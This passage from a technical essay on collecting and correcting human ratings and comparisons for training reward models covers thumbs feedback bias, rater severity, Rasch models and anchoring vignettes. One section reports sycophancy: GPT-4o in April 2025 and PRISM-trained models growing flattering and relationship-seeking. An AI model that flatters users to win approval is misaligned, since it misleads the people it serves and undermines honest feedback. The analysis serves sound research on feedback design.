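loss for a thumbs-down = w_down × (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

Suppose training has doubled the probability of an answer, so that s is 0.69, and that β is 1, z is 0 and both weights are 1. If the answer had a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.33, and making the answer still more likely would reduce the loss. If the answer had a thumbs-down, the loss is 0.67, and training would make the answer less likely.

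Developers can use the weights w_up and w_down to compensate when one kind of click is more common than the other. If 95 of every 100 clicks are thumbs-up, giving each thumbs-up a weight of 1 and each thumbs-down a weight of 19 makes the total weights equal, since 95 × 1 = 5 × 19. However, the weights cannot make a click at one end as informative as a click at the other, and one accidental thumbs-down now counts as much as 19 thumbs-up.

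Severity still affects training with this method, because a strict user's thumbs-down on a decent answer enters the training data as an example of a bad one. Spread mostly disappears when users click, because a delighted user and a mildly pleased one press the same button, if they press it at all.

### Who presses the button?

Paid raters give an answer for nearly every item on their list, although they can sometimes skip one. Chatbot users volunteer their thumbs, and most of the replies they read may get none. The clicks are then a sample of opinions in which strong feelings are likely to be overrepresented. Here is an invented example with two styles of answer, each shown to 1,000 users:

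| | Plain answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 900 | 800 |
| Thumbs-up | 9 (1% of satisfied users) | 24 (3% of satisfied users) |
| Thumbs-down | 10 (10% of dissatisfied users) | 20 (10% of dissatisfied users) |
| Users who press nothing | 981 | 956 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 47% | 55% |

The plain answers satisfy more people, but the flattering ones score better in the table because people who feel flattered are more likely to press the button. Both styles also look much worse in the table than they are, since dissatisfied users press the button more often than satisfied ones. A developer who only needs to rank the two styles could accept the second error, but not the first, because it reverses the ranking.

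A missing rating is hard to use as data because it could mean that the answer was fine, that the user did not notice the buttons, or that the user gave up and left. Recording it as a middle score would treat all these cases as the same. Developers can ask a random sample of users for ratings and compare them with the ratings that users volunteer. If most of the sample replies, the comparison would show how much the volunteers differ from everyone else.

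Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are also better at recording faults that users notice immediately than faults that take time to appear. A user can judge at once whether a reply is friendly or well organised, but might discover only a week later that its legal advice was wrong. Few people would go back to an old conversation to withdraw a thumbs-up.

### How far do thumbs explain the GPT-4o failure?

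OpenAI attributed the April 2025 GPT-4o failure to a combination of changes that may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The changes involved user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

OpenAI said the thumbs data was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It made no similar claim about a thumbs-up, which might reward a correct answer or merely a pleasing one. It also believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

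Adding a second reward signal can cause problems if it weakens the influence of the main one, even if the added signal is mostly sound. Suppose the main reward model gives a candid answer 2.0 and a flattering one 1.5, while a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks gives them 0 and 1. If the developer adds the second score with a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 2.0 to 1.7. With a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.3 to 2.0. The developer's choice of weight changes the result even though the clicks stay the same. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely this example matches what happened.

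Based on OpenAI's account, thumbs data likely contributed to the sycophancy, but it can't be called the sole cause because the company did not isolate its effect. OpenAI also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It acknowledged failures in its checks before release. They included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

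There is better evidence that sycophancy does not require a two-point scale. Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on PRISM became more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user and more verbose. PRISM used a slider and paid its participants to score replies, so neither a coarse scale nor voluntary clicking can explain that result. The more likely cause, both there and at OpenAI, is that people reward agreeable answers when they judge them on the spot. However, the models and training methods differed from OpenAI's, so the experiment does not show how much the thumbs ratings contributed to sycophancy in April 2025.

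## How does use of the scale become influence over the result?

When a developer averages ratings, each rater's influence on the result depends partly on how much of the scale that rater uses. Someone who scores two answers 10 and 4 moves the gap between the answers' averages six times as far as someone who scores them 7 and 6. A simple average therefore weights raters unequally, even though it appears to give each of them an equal say.

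### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose n raters each score answers A and B. Severity affects both of a rater's scores equally, so it cancels out of the gap between them, as it does in a comparison. Ignoring rounding, what remains is the rater's spread, b_i, times the difference between the rater's opinions of the two answers, u_iA and u_iB. The gap between the averages is the mean of these amounts:

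average for A − average for B = (1/n) × Σ b_i × (u_iA − u_iB)

Σ means adding up the terms for all n raters. Suppose Maya, whose spread is 1, thinks A is better by 2, while Tom, whose spread is 0.5, thinks B is better by 2. Their opinions are equally strong, but Maya contributes 2 points and Tom contributes −1 because her spread is twice his. A therefore leads by half a point on average.

Subtracting one of a rater's scores from another cancels out how harsh or lenient that rater is, but only while the scores stay clear of the ends of the scale. On a ten-point scale, a lenient rater who would give two responses 12 and 9 if the scale allowed it has to record 10 and 9, so a three-point preference shrinks to one point. A harsher rater with the same opinions could record 8 and 5 and keep the full three-point difference.

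A reward model trained to predict ratings inherits these weights, because its best prediction is the average. Training on graded comparisons can also favour raters who spread their ratings widely. Suppose Maya uses the strongest label for A and Tom, who feels just as strongly, uses the next one down for B. Plain comparisons would give A a 50% chance of winning. With Meta's larger margins, which are 3 for Maya's label and 2 for Tom's, the total loss is lowest when A leads by 0.5 points, half the difference between the margins. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead to a 62% chance of winning. If the developer multiplies the losses by 3 and 2 instead, Maya in effect casts three votes to Tom's two, and A's chance is 60%.

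### When raters score different outputs

When different people score models A and B, differences in how severely they rate can change the result. Suppose four raters all think the two models are equally good. Three lenient raters give every answer an 8, and a severe one gives every answer a 5. If two lenient raters score only model A, it averages 8. If the third lenient rater and the severe one score only model B, it averages 6.5. Model A wins by 1.5 points although no rater prefers it. If all four had scored both models, each model would have averaged 7.25.

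Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much the assignment of raters matters. Professional translators marked the errors in translations by 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three raters scored every system's version of each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies from the same data. They then checked how often a repeat of a study would agree on the direction of every significant difference the original found.

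For English-German, this happened about twice as often when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without restrictions. Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but of different documents, helped less. Both arrangements cancel a rater's general harshness, but only the first also cancels a rater's reaction to the document itself, such as strict views on legal prose.

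### One set of scores, two winners

Even when everyone scores everything, the choice of method can decide the winner. Here three raters score three answers from 1 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The next table applies seven methods to these nine numbers.

| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.33 | 6.00 | 3.67 | A |
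| Average after subtracting each rater's own average | 1.67 | 0.33 | −2.00 | A |
| Average standardised score | 0.45 | 0.73 | −1.17 | B |
| Rivals beaten by a majority | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Rank points (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 5 | 0 | B |
| Thumbs-up for 6 or more | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Thumbs-up for 7 or more | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The averages are 22/3 for A, 18/3 for B and 11/3 for C. Rater 1 prefers A to B by six points and the other two prefer B by one point each, so A leads by (6 − 1 − 1)/3, or 1.33 points. Rater 1 would outweigh the other two by scoring A anything more than two points above B.

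A majority looks only at the order. Raters 2 and 3 put B above A, and everyone puts both above C, so B beats two rivals and A beats one. With rank points, each rater gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. A gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and B gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. (Both methods are old voting rules with known strengths and faults, which come up later.)

A standardised score is the original score minus the rater's own average, divided by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. Rater 1 has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.742, so 10, 4 and 1 become 1.336, −0.267 and −1.069. Raters 2 and 3 each have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.816, so 6, 7 and 5 become 0, 1.225 and −1.225. A's new average is 1.336/3, or 0.45, and B's is (−0.267 + 1.225 + 1.225)/3, or 0.73.

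The thumbs results depend on whether raters give a thumbs-up to a response they would score 6, as two of them scored A. If they do, A gets three thumbs-up and B gets two. If they give one only for a 7, A gets one, from rater 1, and B still gets two. This cut-off can shift without anyone intending it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven language models labelled the tweets from Kern and colleagues' layout experiment. Showing the tweets six at a time instead of one lowered the share marked offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points, with the definitions unchanged.

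### Rescaling each rater's scores

The simplest correction for severity is to subtract each rater's average from their scores. This doesn't change the gap between A and B in the example, because severity had already cancelled out. It can help when raters score different outputs, but only if they all receive a comparable mix. In the four-rater example, each person scored one model, so subtraction would give every rater, and therefore both models, an average of zero. This would remove the false gap of 1.5 points, along with any real difference between the models.

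Dividing by the spread gives raters more equal influence, but it also inflates small differences. In the three-answer example, rater 1's six-point preference for A becomes 1.60, and the one-point preferences for B become 1.22 each. If rater 2 chose 7 over 6 on a whim, that choice now counts about three-quarters as much as rater 1's six-point preference. If a rater gives three answers the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the scores cannot be standardised.

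Developers can reduce this problem by calculating each rater's average and spread from many past scores, so that a single batch has little effect. These estimates need a fair amount of data. With three roughly bell-shaped scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about half, and with 26 it is off by about 14%.

In the translation study, harsh raters marked more errors or more serious ones, which gave them larger scores, so they tended to dominate the averages. Riley and colleagues compared three ways to correct for this. The first gave all raters the same average, the second did that and then gave extra weight to raters who found more errors, and the third standardised the scores. Standardising made the rankings most repeatable. The benefit was large when they assigned translations to raters without restrictions, and often small when each rater had scored every system on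 the same documents. They recommend standardising, but only weakly, because a well-designed study needs less correction.

Their measure rewards only repeatability, and Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could also be further from the true one.

Converting each rater's scores to ranks removes the effects of severity, spread and uneven steps, but it discards the size of the differences between answers. Ranks also depend on the batch. A rater who sees three excellent answers must still rank one last, and that answer gets the same zero as the worst answer in a poor batch.

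### Giving each rater an offset and a slope

A developer can also estimate raters' habits and the quality of the outputs at the same time. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, did this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Eight mental health experts scored the five possible answers to each of 57 questions about psychiatric triage and record-keeping from 0 to 100. The researchers turned each expert's scores into comparisons, dropped the ties and fitted this formula:

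P(rater i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g_i + s_i × (r_A − r_B))))

The rater's slope, s_i, controls how closely their choices follow the shared scores r_A and r_B. If A scores 1 point higher than B and the offset is zero, a rater with a slope of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, while a rater with a slope of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. In the formula, the offset, g_i, favours whichever answer comes first in the pair. It cannot be severity, because severity cancels in a comparison.

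A rater's slope reflects how easily the shared scores predict that rater's choices, not how widely the rater's scores are spread. Spread had no effect because the model used only the order of each expert's scores. The model gives more weight to the choices of raters with high slopes. A rater who often departs from the common order gets a low slope and less influence, even if that rater has noticed a fault that the others missed.

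Lamparth and colleagues kept this adjustment small by penalising slopes far from 1 and offsets far from 0, and by allowing only slopes between 0.5 and 2. They reasoned that most differences in strictness between clinicians are probably legitimate professional judgment. With the adjustment, the answer that the question's author considered best always ranked among the top three, whereas the ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked it last on at least one question. The researchers call this an imperfect test because the author's choice was one opinion on questions designed to be ambiguous.

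Comparisons also gave the experts no way to record that an answer was plainly wrong. After the model was fitted, one of the experts picked out answers that broke clinical procedure or contained factual errors, and the researchers set the probabilities of those answers to zero by hand.

In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (Gantt, Kane and White, 2020), raters judged whether one sentence followed from another. A model that learned each rater's shift in ratings, and on slider questions their tendency to favor the ends of the scale, predicted ratings much better than one that ignored who was answering. Predictions did not improve further when the model also learned how each rater interpreted the sentences. This suggests that the raters differed mainly in how they used the scale, although the underlying language model may have missed the features on which their interpretations differed.

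The benefit disappeared for raters the model had not seen before. On slider data, the personal shifts raised the score for known raters from 0.35 to 1.53, where 1 is the best any model could do without knowing the rater. For new raters, the model with shifts scored 0.20, while the model that ignored raters scored 0.31. A developer who replaces half of the raters each month would therefore have to keep estimating new shifts.

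### Rasch models and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Exam boards face the same problem when different examiners mark different students. Many of them use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which places outputs, questions and raters on one scale. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 social media comments. They recruited 11,143 raters, who answered ten questions about each comment, covering matters from disrespect to calls for genocide. The model predicts the choice between two neighbouring answers, k and k − 1:

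log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k. Since higher answers mean more hateful, a rater with high severity seldom calls a comment hateful.

Suppose θ is 2 and both δ and τ_k are 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 1, so this rater chooses the higher of the two answers 73% of the time. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the probability falls to 50%. Some disagreement between these two raters is therefore expected, and the model uses the pattern across all their ratings to estimate how much of it is due to severity. Kennedy and colleagues also removed raters whose answers did not fit any consistent level of severity.

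Kennedy and colleagues estimated severity with a reliability of 94%, so most of the variation in the estimates reflected stable differences between raters rather than estimation error. But severity in this model is relative to the other raters. If nearly all of them share a bias, it will appear in the model's estimates as a property of the comments.

#### What a Rasch model leaves alone

The formula has no term for spread, so it treats a one-point preference from every rater as equally informative. If the same raters score every output, a Rasch model therefore ranks the outputs by total score, just as the raw average does, and would pick A in the three-rater example. Giving each rater personal hurdles, which lets the model account for raters who avoid the ends of the scale, does not change that order. Rasch models are useful when raters score different outputs.

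Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, report that such a correction greatly changed a ranking. They reanalysed an OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them AI systems. By raw averages, T5 was the best AI system and a system trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above all the other systems and the human-written summaries.

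There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so most of the effect of rater severity already cancels out in the raw averages. The researchers fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint model from the data. Separate models may not share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking could come from comparing numbers on different scales. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

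#### When severity is more than one number

A single severity for each rater may also be too simple. Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) had nine language models answer the hate speech questions and placed them on the scale that Kennedy and colleagues built from human ratings. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person, but each model's severity varied by question. The models were especially likely to answer yes to the overall question about hate speech, and generally less likely than their overall severity predicted to see violence or genocide in a comment. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, severity differed significantly from the model's overall level.

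Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted, in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. Every model was more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than its overall severity implied. These raters were AI systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people, but Maurer and colleagues' finding about age and hateful words suggests that human severity can also depend on content. A developer can add a term for each combination, but estimating these terms requires more ratings.

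The method has other drawbacks. To make the hate speech scale work, researchers had to merge answer options that raters did not use in a consistent order, so a five-option question about genocide became a yes-or-no question. Sachdeva and Boudol say that designing and checking the questions takes substantial extra work. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which item response models were developed.

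### Shared answers and anchoring vignettes

Correcting for severity requires telling harsh raters from raters who received poor answers. The most direct way is to have everyone rate a few of the same answers, called *anchor items*. If two raters differ by two points on the anchors, the developer can attribute about two points of the difference between their other scores to the raters rather than the answers.

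An *anchoring vignette* is an anchor written for the purpose, usually a short description of a case at a chosen level. Survey researchers use vignettes to compare people who understand a scale differently. Respondents rate a few imaginary cases as well as their own situation, and the researchers look at where the real rating falls among the imaginary ones. For AI outputs, a developer could write a poor, a decent and an excellent answer to one question and mix them into everyone's work:

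| | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|
| Poor vignette | 3 | 5 |
| Decent vignette | 5 | 7 |
| Excellent vignette | 8 | 9 |
| New answer | 6 | 6 |
| Position of the new answer | Between decent and excellent | Between poor and decent |

The vignettes show that the two 6s mean different things, even if the steps on the scale are unequal. However, the method loses detail because three vignettes give only seven positions (below all three, level with one, between two adjacent ones, or above all three). It also cannot place a rater who scores the vignettes in the wrong order.

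The method also assumes that raters apply the same standard to the vignettes as to everything else, which might not hold if they recognise the vignettes as a test. And it assumes that raters agree with each other about how good each vignette is. If rater Y prizes brevity and the "decent" vignette is short, a high score reflects Y's taste, but the correction will treat it as leniency.

### When a wide gap is information

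A serious objection to all these corrections is that rater 1 may have been right. Suppose the three answers in the example are for someone who takes a blood thinner and asks about ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A warns that the combination can cause bleeding. Answer B is friendlier and better organised but leaves out the warning, and answer C suggests a double dose. Rater 1 is a pharmacist, and raters 2 and 3 judged the writing.

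In that case, the six-point gap is the most valuable information in the table. Standardising, ranks and majorities all discard it and select the answer that could put someone in hospital. Whitfill and Slocum's example of the two models and the medical error shows the same problem with plain comparisons. The average picks the right answer here, but it would have given rater 1's score the same weight if they had scored B a 4 because they disliked bullet points.

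Because of the identification problem, the scores in the table cannot show which explanation is true, but other data could. The easiest to obtain is rater 1's record on ordinary prompts. After dividing A's advantage by each rater's usual spread in past work, A still wins if rater 1's spread is less than three times that of the others. Suppose all three raters normally have a standard deviation of 1.5. Then A leads by (6 − 1 − 1)/1.5/3, or 0.89, because a six-point gap is unusual for rater 1. If rater 1 normally has a standard deviation of 3.6 and the others 0.9, B wins by 0.19, because a six-point gap is ordinary for rater 1.

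A rater whose scores vary widely may still be someone who feels strongly about everything. Vignettes with planted faults would help to check this. A developer could make two copies of a sound answer, adding a clumsy sentence to one and a dangerous dose to the other. A rater who takes six points off both is using a wide range indiscriminately, while one who takes off one point for the clumsy sentence and six for the dose is reporting a difference in importance.

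The developer could also tell raters 2 and 3 about the interaction with blood thinners and ask them to score again. If they lower B from 7 to 3, they had missed the problem, and their original scores should carry little weight. If they keep the 7, they disagree about how much the warning matters, and the developer can't resolve that with a statistical correction.

For known dangers, a separate yes-or-no question about whether an answer could cause harm would record that information in a form that normalisation does not alter. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study did something similar by marking each error and how serious it was before a formula calculated the score. This shows why a score is low, but it does not prevent some translators from being harsher than others. The researchers suspect that translators often disagreed about whether the same error was minor or major.

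### How many answers do raters need to share?

To put all raters on one scale, the developer needs every rater to be linked to every other by answers they both rated, either directly or through a chain of other raters. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of why people want to dance, linked its 99 raters with only four pieces of music each. Each rater shared two pieces with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first.

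Such a ring connects everyone but compares distant raters poorly. Suppose individual ratings are off by about one point. Two shared answers are then enough to estimate the difference in severity between neighbours to within about 1 point. For raters on opposite sides of the ring, errors accumulate over nearly 50 links and the total error is about 5 points, which is too large to be useful on a ten-point scale. If everyone instead scored the same six anchors, the error would be about 0.6 points for any pair. The music study asked several questions about each piece, so its errors would have been smaller.

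Medical schools have tested how far they can reduce the number of anchors. In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, examiners scored the students in front of them and the same four recorded performances, which researchers used to adjust the students' marks. Adjustments based on three recordings were nearly the same as those based on all four. With two, the correlation fell to about 0.85 on average, and the result depended more on which recordings they used.

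The number of anchors needed also depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If the anchors' true quality is known and ratings are off by about one point, the developer can estimate a rater's severity to within about 0.4 points with six anchors and 0.2 with 25. Spread is harder to estimate, and the choice of anchors matters more than their number. With six anchors whose true quality is 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, the developer could estimate a spread of 1 to within about 0.14. If all six were 7s or 8s, the error would be about 0.8, too large to distinguish Maya from Tom.

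Kennedy and colleagues followed this logic. Each of their raters scored 26 comments, and six of these came from a reference set covering six levels from supportive to genocidal. Each of the other 20 also went to three more raters, in varying combinations, which linked all the raters in a single network. The reference comments took up 23% of each rater's time.

Other recommendations seem to conflict. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters for each output, in overlapping groups. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, a study of clinical exams, recommends at least two raters for each candidate, in combinations that change several times. But Riley and colleagues found that, on a fixed budget, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

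If one person scores every system's answer to a prompt, that rater's severity cancels out when the systems are compared. A developer who only wants to rank systems therefore doesn't need to estimate severity, and can spend money on more prompts instead of on having several raters score the same answers. That overlap is necessary when each rater sees only some of the systems, or when the scores of individual answers will train a reward model.

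Anchors given only at the start of a project can also go out of date. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* treats severity as changing over time, as when raters grow stricter or more tired. Assigning each rater a fixed severity would blend their early and late standards, so a developer who compares this month's model with last month's needs some of the same anchors in both batches.

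## Do ratings and comparisons train the same model?

Ratings and comparisons of the same answers often put them in different orders, though much of the difference comes from ties and from ordinary disagreement between raters. If the orders matched, a developer could choose between the two formats mostly on cost.

### How often do the formats disagree?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen people rated 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, one at a time. Thirteen others compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. GPT-3.5 also did both tasks, which gave about 42,000 pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4.

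The ratings and the comparisons disagreed in 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5.

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tied, comparison had a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings had a winner, comparison tied | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format, and outright reversals were much rarer. Even so, the two formats were only loosely related. People's ratings matched the comparisons in 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 33% expected by chance. For GPT-3.5, the match rate was 42%, compared with 38% by chance.

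In the human data, the change of raters may explain more of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons than the change of format does. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three other people's. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between the human ratings and comparisons in the table was 63.1%. But the table pools three raters on each side, which should raise agreement, so the format probably had some effect of its own.

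That explanation doesn't work for GPT-3.5, since the same model gave both kinds of judgment with its randomness turned off. But its comparisons sometimes depended on the order of the responses. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped, which contributed to ties in 47.1% of pairs. GPT-4 did a little better in a small follow-up, with 50% disagreement. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are weak evidence about current AI raters.

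Seeing two answers together may change how people score them. Bansal and colleagues also had people rate both answers in a pair side by side on a 1-to-7 scale, and the resulting order disagreed with the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that raters attend to different qualities in each setting. In one of their examples, the people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the dense answer down. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, in which people rate dense answers higher and give more weight to accuracy when comparing, so the examples don't support a general rule.

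### Why can two equal ratings hide a preference?

Suppose a rater scores each answer by feel, then rounds to the nearest whole number. Answers at 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4, even though they are 0.8 points apart, while answers at 4.4 and 4.6 get a 4 and a 5 with only 0.2 points between them. A direct comparison could pick up the difference between the first two answers, which the ratings lost.

Averaging several raters' scores and rounding the result can hide more differences between answers. If three raters give one answer 5, 6 and 6 and another 6, 6 and 7, the averages are 5.67 and 6.33, and both round to 6. Ratings also can't distinguish between answers that all get the top score. In Bansal and colleagues' study, about 80% of the answers scored above 4, and people gave a large share of them a perfect 7.

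Two answers can also be equal on the quality that raters scored but differ on another. Wang and colleagues asked raters to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, then to give one overall preference. A rater could find two answers equally helpful and still prefer the shorter one.

All of this could contribute to the consistent preferences that Wang and colleagues found in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But their cleaning procedure could have produced some of those preferences. Raters had no tie option, and the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments out of three to five. If raters saw no difference and chose "slightly better" for one side at random, three raters would all agree a quarter of the time. Among four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and among five, at least three always would. The true share of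 hidden preferences may be lower than 45.5%.

Apart from these pairs, the ratings and graded comparisons in this dataset matched closely. The gap between two helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated strength of preference. The scores differed by one point in 58% of the slight preferences and by three or four points in 93.4% of the strongest.

The two studies gave raters different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' raters saw both answers while rating them and stated their preference straight afterwards, so they were already comparing the answers and could easily keep their ratings and preferences consistent. Ratings from people who see one answer at a time would probably match comparisons less well.

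### Does the difference reach the trained model?

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings. The table gives the gain in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer, in percentage points.

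| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. The left-hand column supports this, but the right-hand column hardly does. With 553 prompts, sampling alone makes a win rate uncertain by about 2 points either way, so a difference of 0.7 is no evidence of an advantage. On these numbers, training on comparisons was better under one test and about level under the other.

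Ties may explain why the models scored so similarly in the ratings test. A tie counted as half a win, and ratings produce more ties than comparisons do. If half of all pairs tie, a 10-point improvement in win rate among the rest raises the overall win rate by only 5 points.

The pattern remained when the researchers turned the ratings into winners and losers before training, so the training formula alone does not explain it. Wang and colleagues similarly report that, in early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on ratings converted into comparisons were weaker than those trained on direct comparisons.

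#### A test on matched data

Wang and colleagues wanted a fairer test, in which ratings and comparisons covered the same prompts and answers and each reward model was trained on data collected for that purpose. They trained all the reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score a better answer above a worse one.

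| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons (winner only) | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons with a margin | 93.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The best model trained only on comparisons and the best trained only on ratings scored 0.3 points apart, too close to say which is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. The combined model's lead fits their view that the two datasets complement each other, but it is less than a point. Moving the combined model's weights further in the direction training had moved them brought its score to 94.1.

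The results may have been close partly because the raters had produced such similar data in both formats. These results don't show that ratings of isolated answers would do as well.

Using preference strength also made little difference when Wang and colleagues trained language models directly on the comparisons with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where an AI system judges answers to difficult prompts, the winner-only, margin and weighted versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about 3 points. Models trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms that used the same reward model scored 58.6 and 85.0. In this study, the choice of training algorithm mattered far more than how the formula used preference strength.

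### Should developers keep weak preferences?

Near-ties can do harm if training treats every winner alike. A pair that raters would split 55 to 45 enters the data as a clear win, just like a pair they would split 99 to 1. Collecting enough judgments to tell the two apart is expensive. For an evenly split pair, a developer needs about 97 judgments to estimate the split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, according to *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

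As a cheaper alternative, Lin and colleagues discarded the near-ties. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons and used it to estimate the gap between the two answers in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps and used it to train a language model. Finally, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the language model's answers to those that raters had preferred in the original data.

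| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps only | Share kept for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The researchers picked these as the best results from several subset sizes after seeing the scores, so the figures somewhat overstate how well both kinds of subset perform. Still, filtering by gap beat random selection at nearly every size they tried. The reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the improvement.

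The low-gap pairs seem to have carried little usable information. When GPT-4 relabeled a sample, it agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. But the gaps were estimated by a reward model rather than by the raters, so a gap can be small because two answers are nearly equal or because the model failed to penalize a fault that the rater saw. If the first reward model doesn't penalize a missing drug warning, the filter may discard the pair that would have trained the next one to do so.

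The soft labels that Liu and colleagues propose keep the weak preferences and can also contain less random error. In the earlier example where 80% of people prefer answer A, a winner-only label from one rater is either 1 or 0, and it typically differs from 0.8 by 0.40. With the tie option, the typical difference falls to 0.24. If 20% of raters choose a clear win for A and 80% choose "slightly better", the average label is still 0.8 and the typical difference is 0.10.

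Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a model could fit purely random labels. A lower value gives a stronger guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. But they assume that the average label stays the same on every scale, which may not be true of real raters. Ties alone would also not be enough to train a reward model, because it could fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

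This argument is compatible with Lin and colleagues' results, because a weak preference that may harm a reward model when labeled as certain can still help when labeled as weak. They compared filtering with using all the pairs or a random subset, but did not test whether soft labels would work better.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal regression to estimate from the data how large a score gap goes with each label, so researchers don't have to choose a number for "slightly better". The resulting models predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one level about 85% of the time. This result may be less impressive than it sounds because preferences tend to cluster near the middle. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, always guessing a tie would be within one level for 55% of pairs.

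### Can comparisons identify the best model?

Whitfill and Slocum present a theorem that no training method can always select the model a developer would most prefer if it uses only comparisons of answers to the same prompt.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. A hospital and a greeting card company agree about both answers, but value the improvements differently:

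| Developer | Value of the better dose answer | Value of the better poem | Model the developer should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
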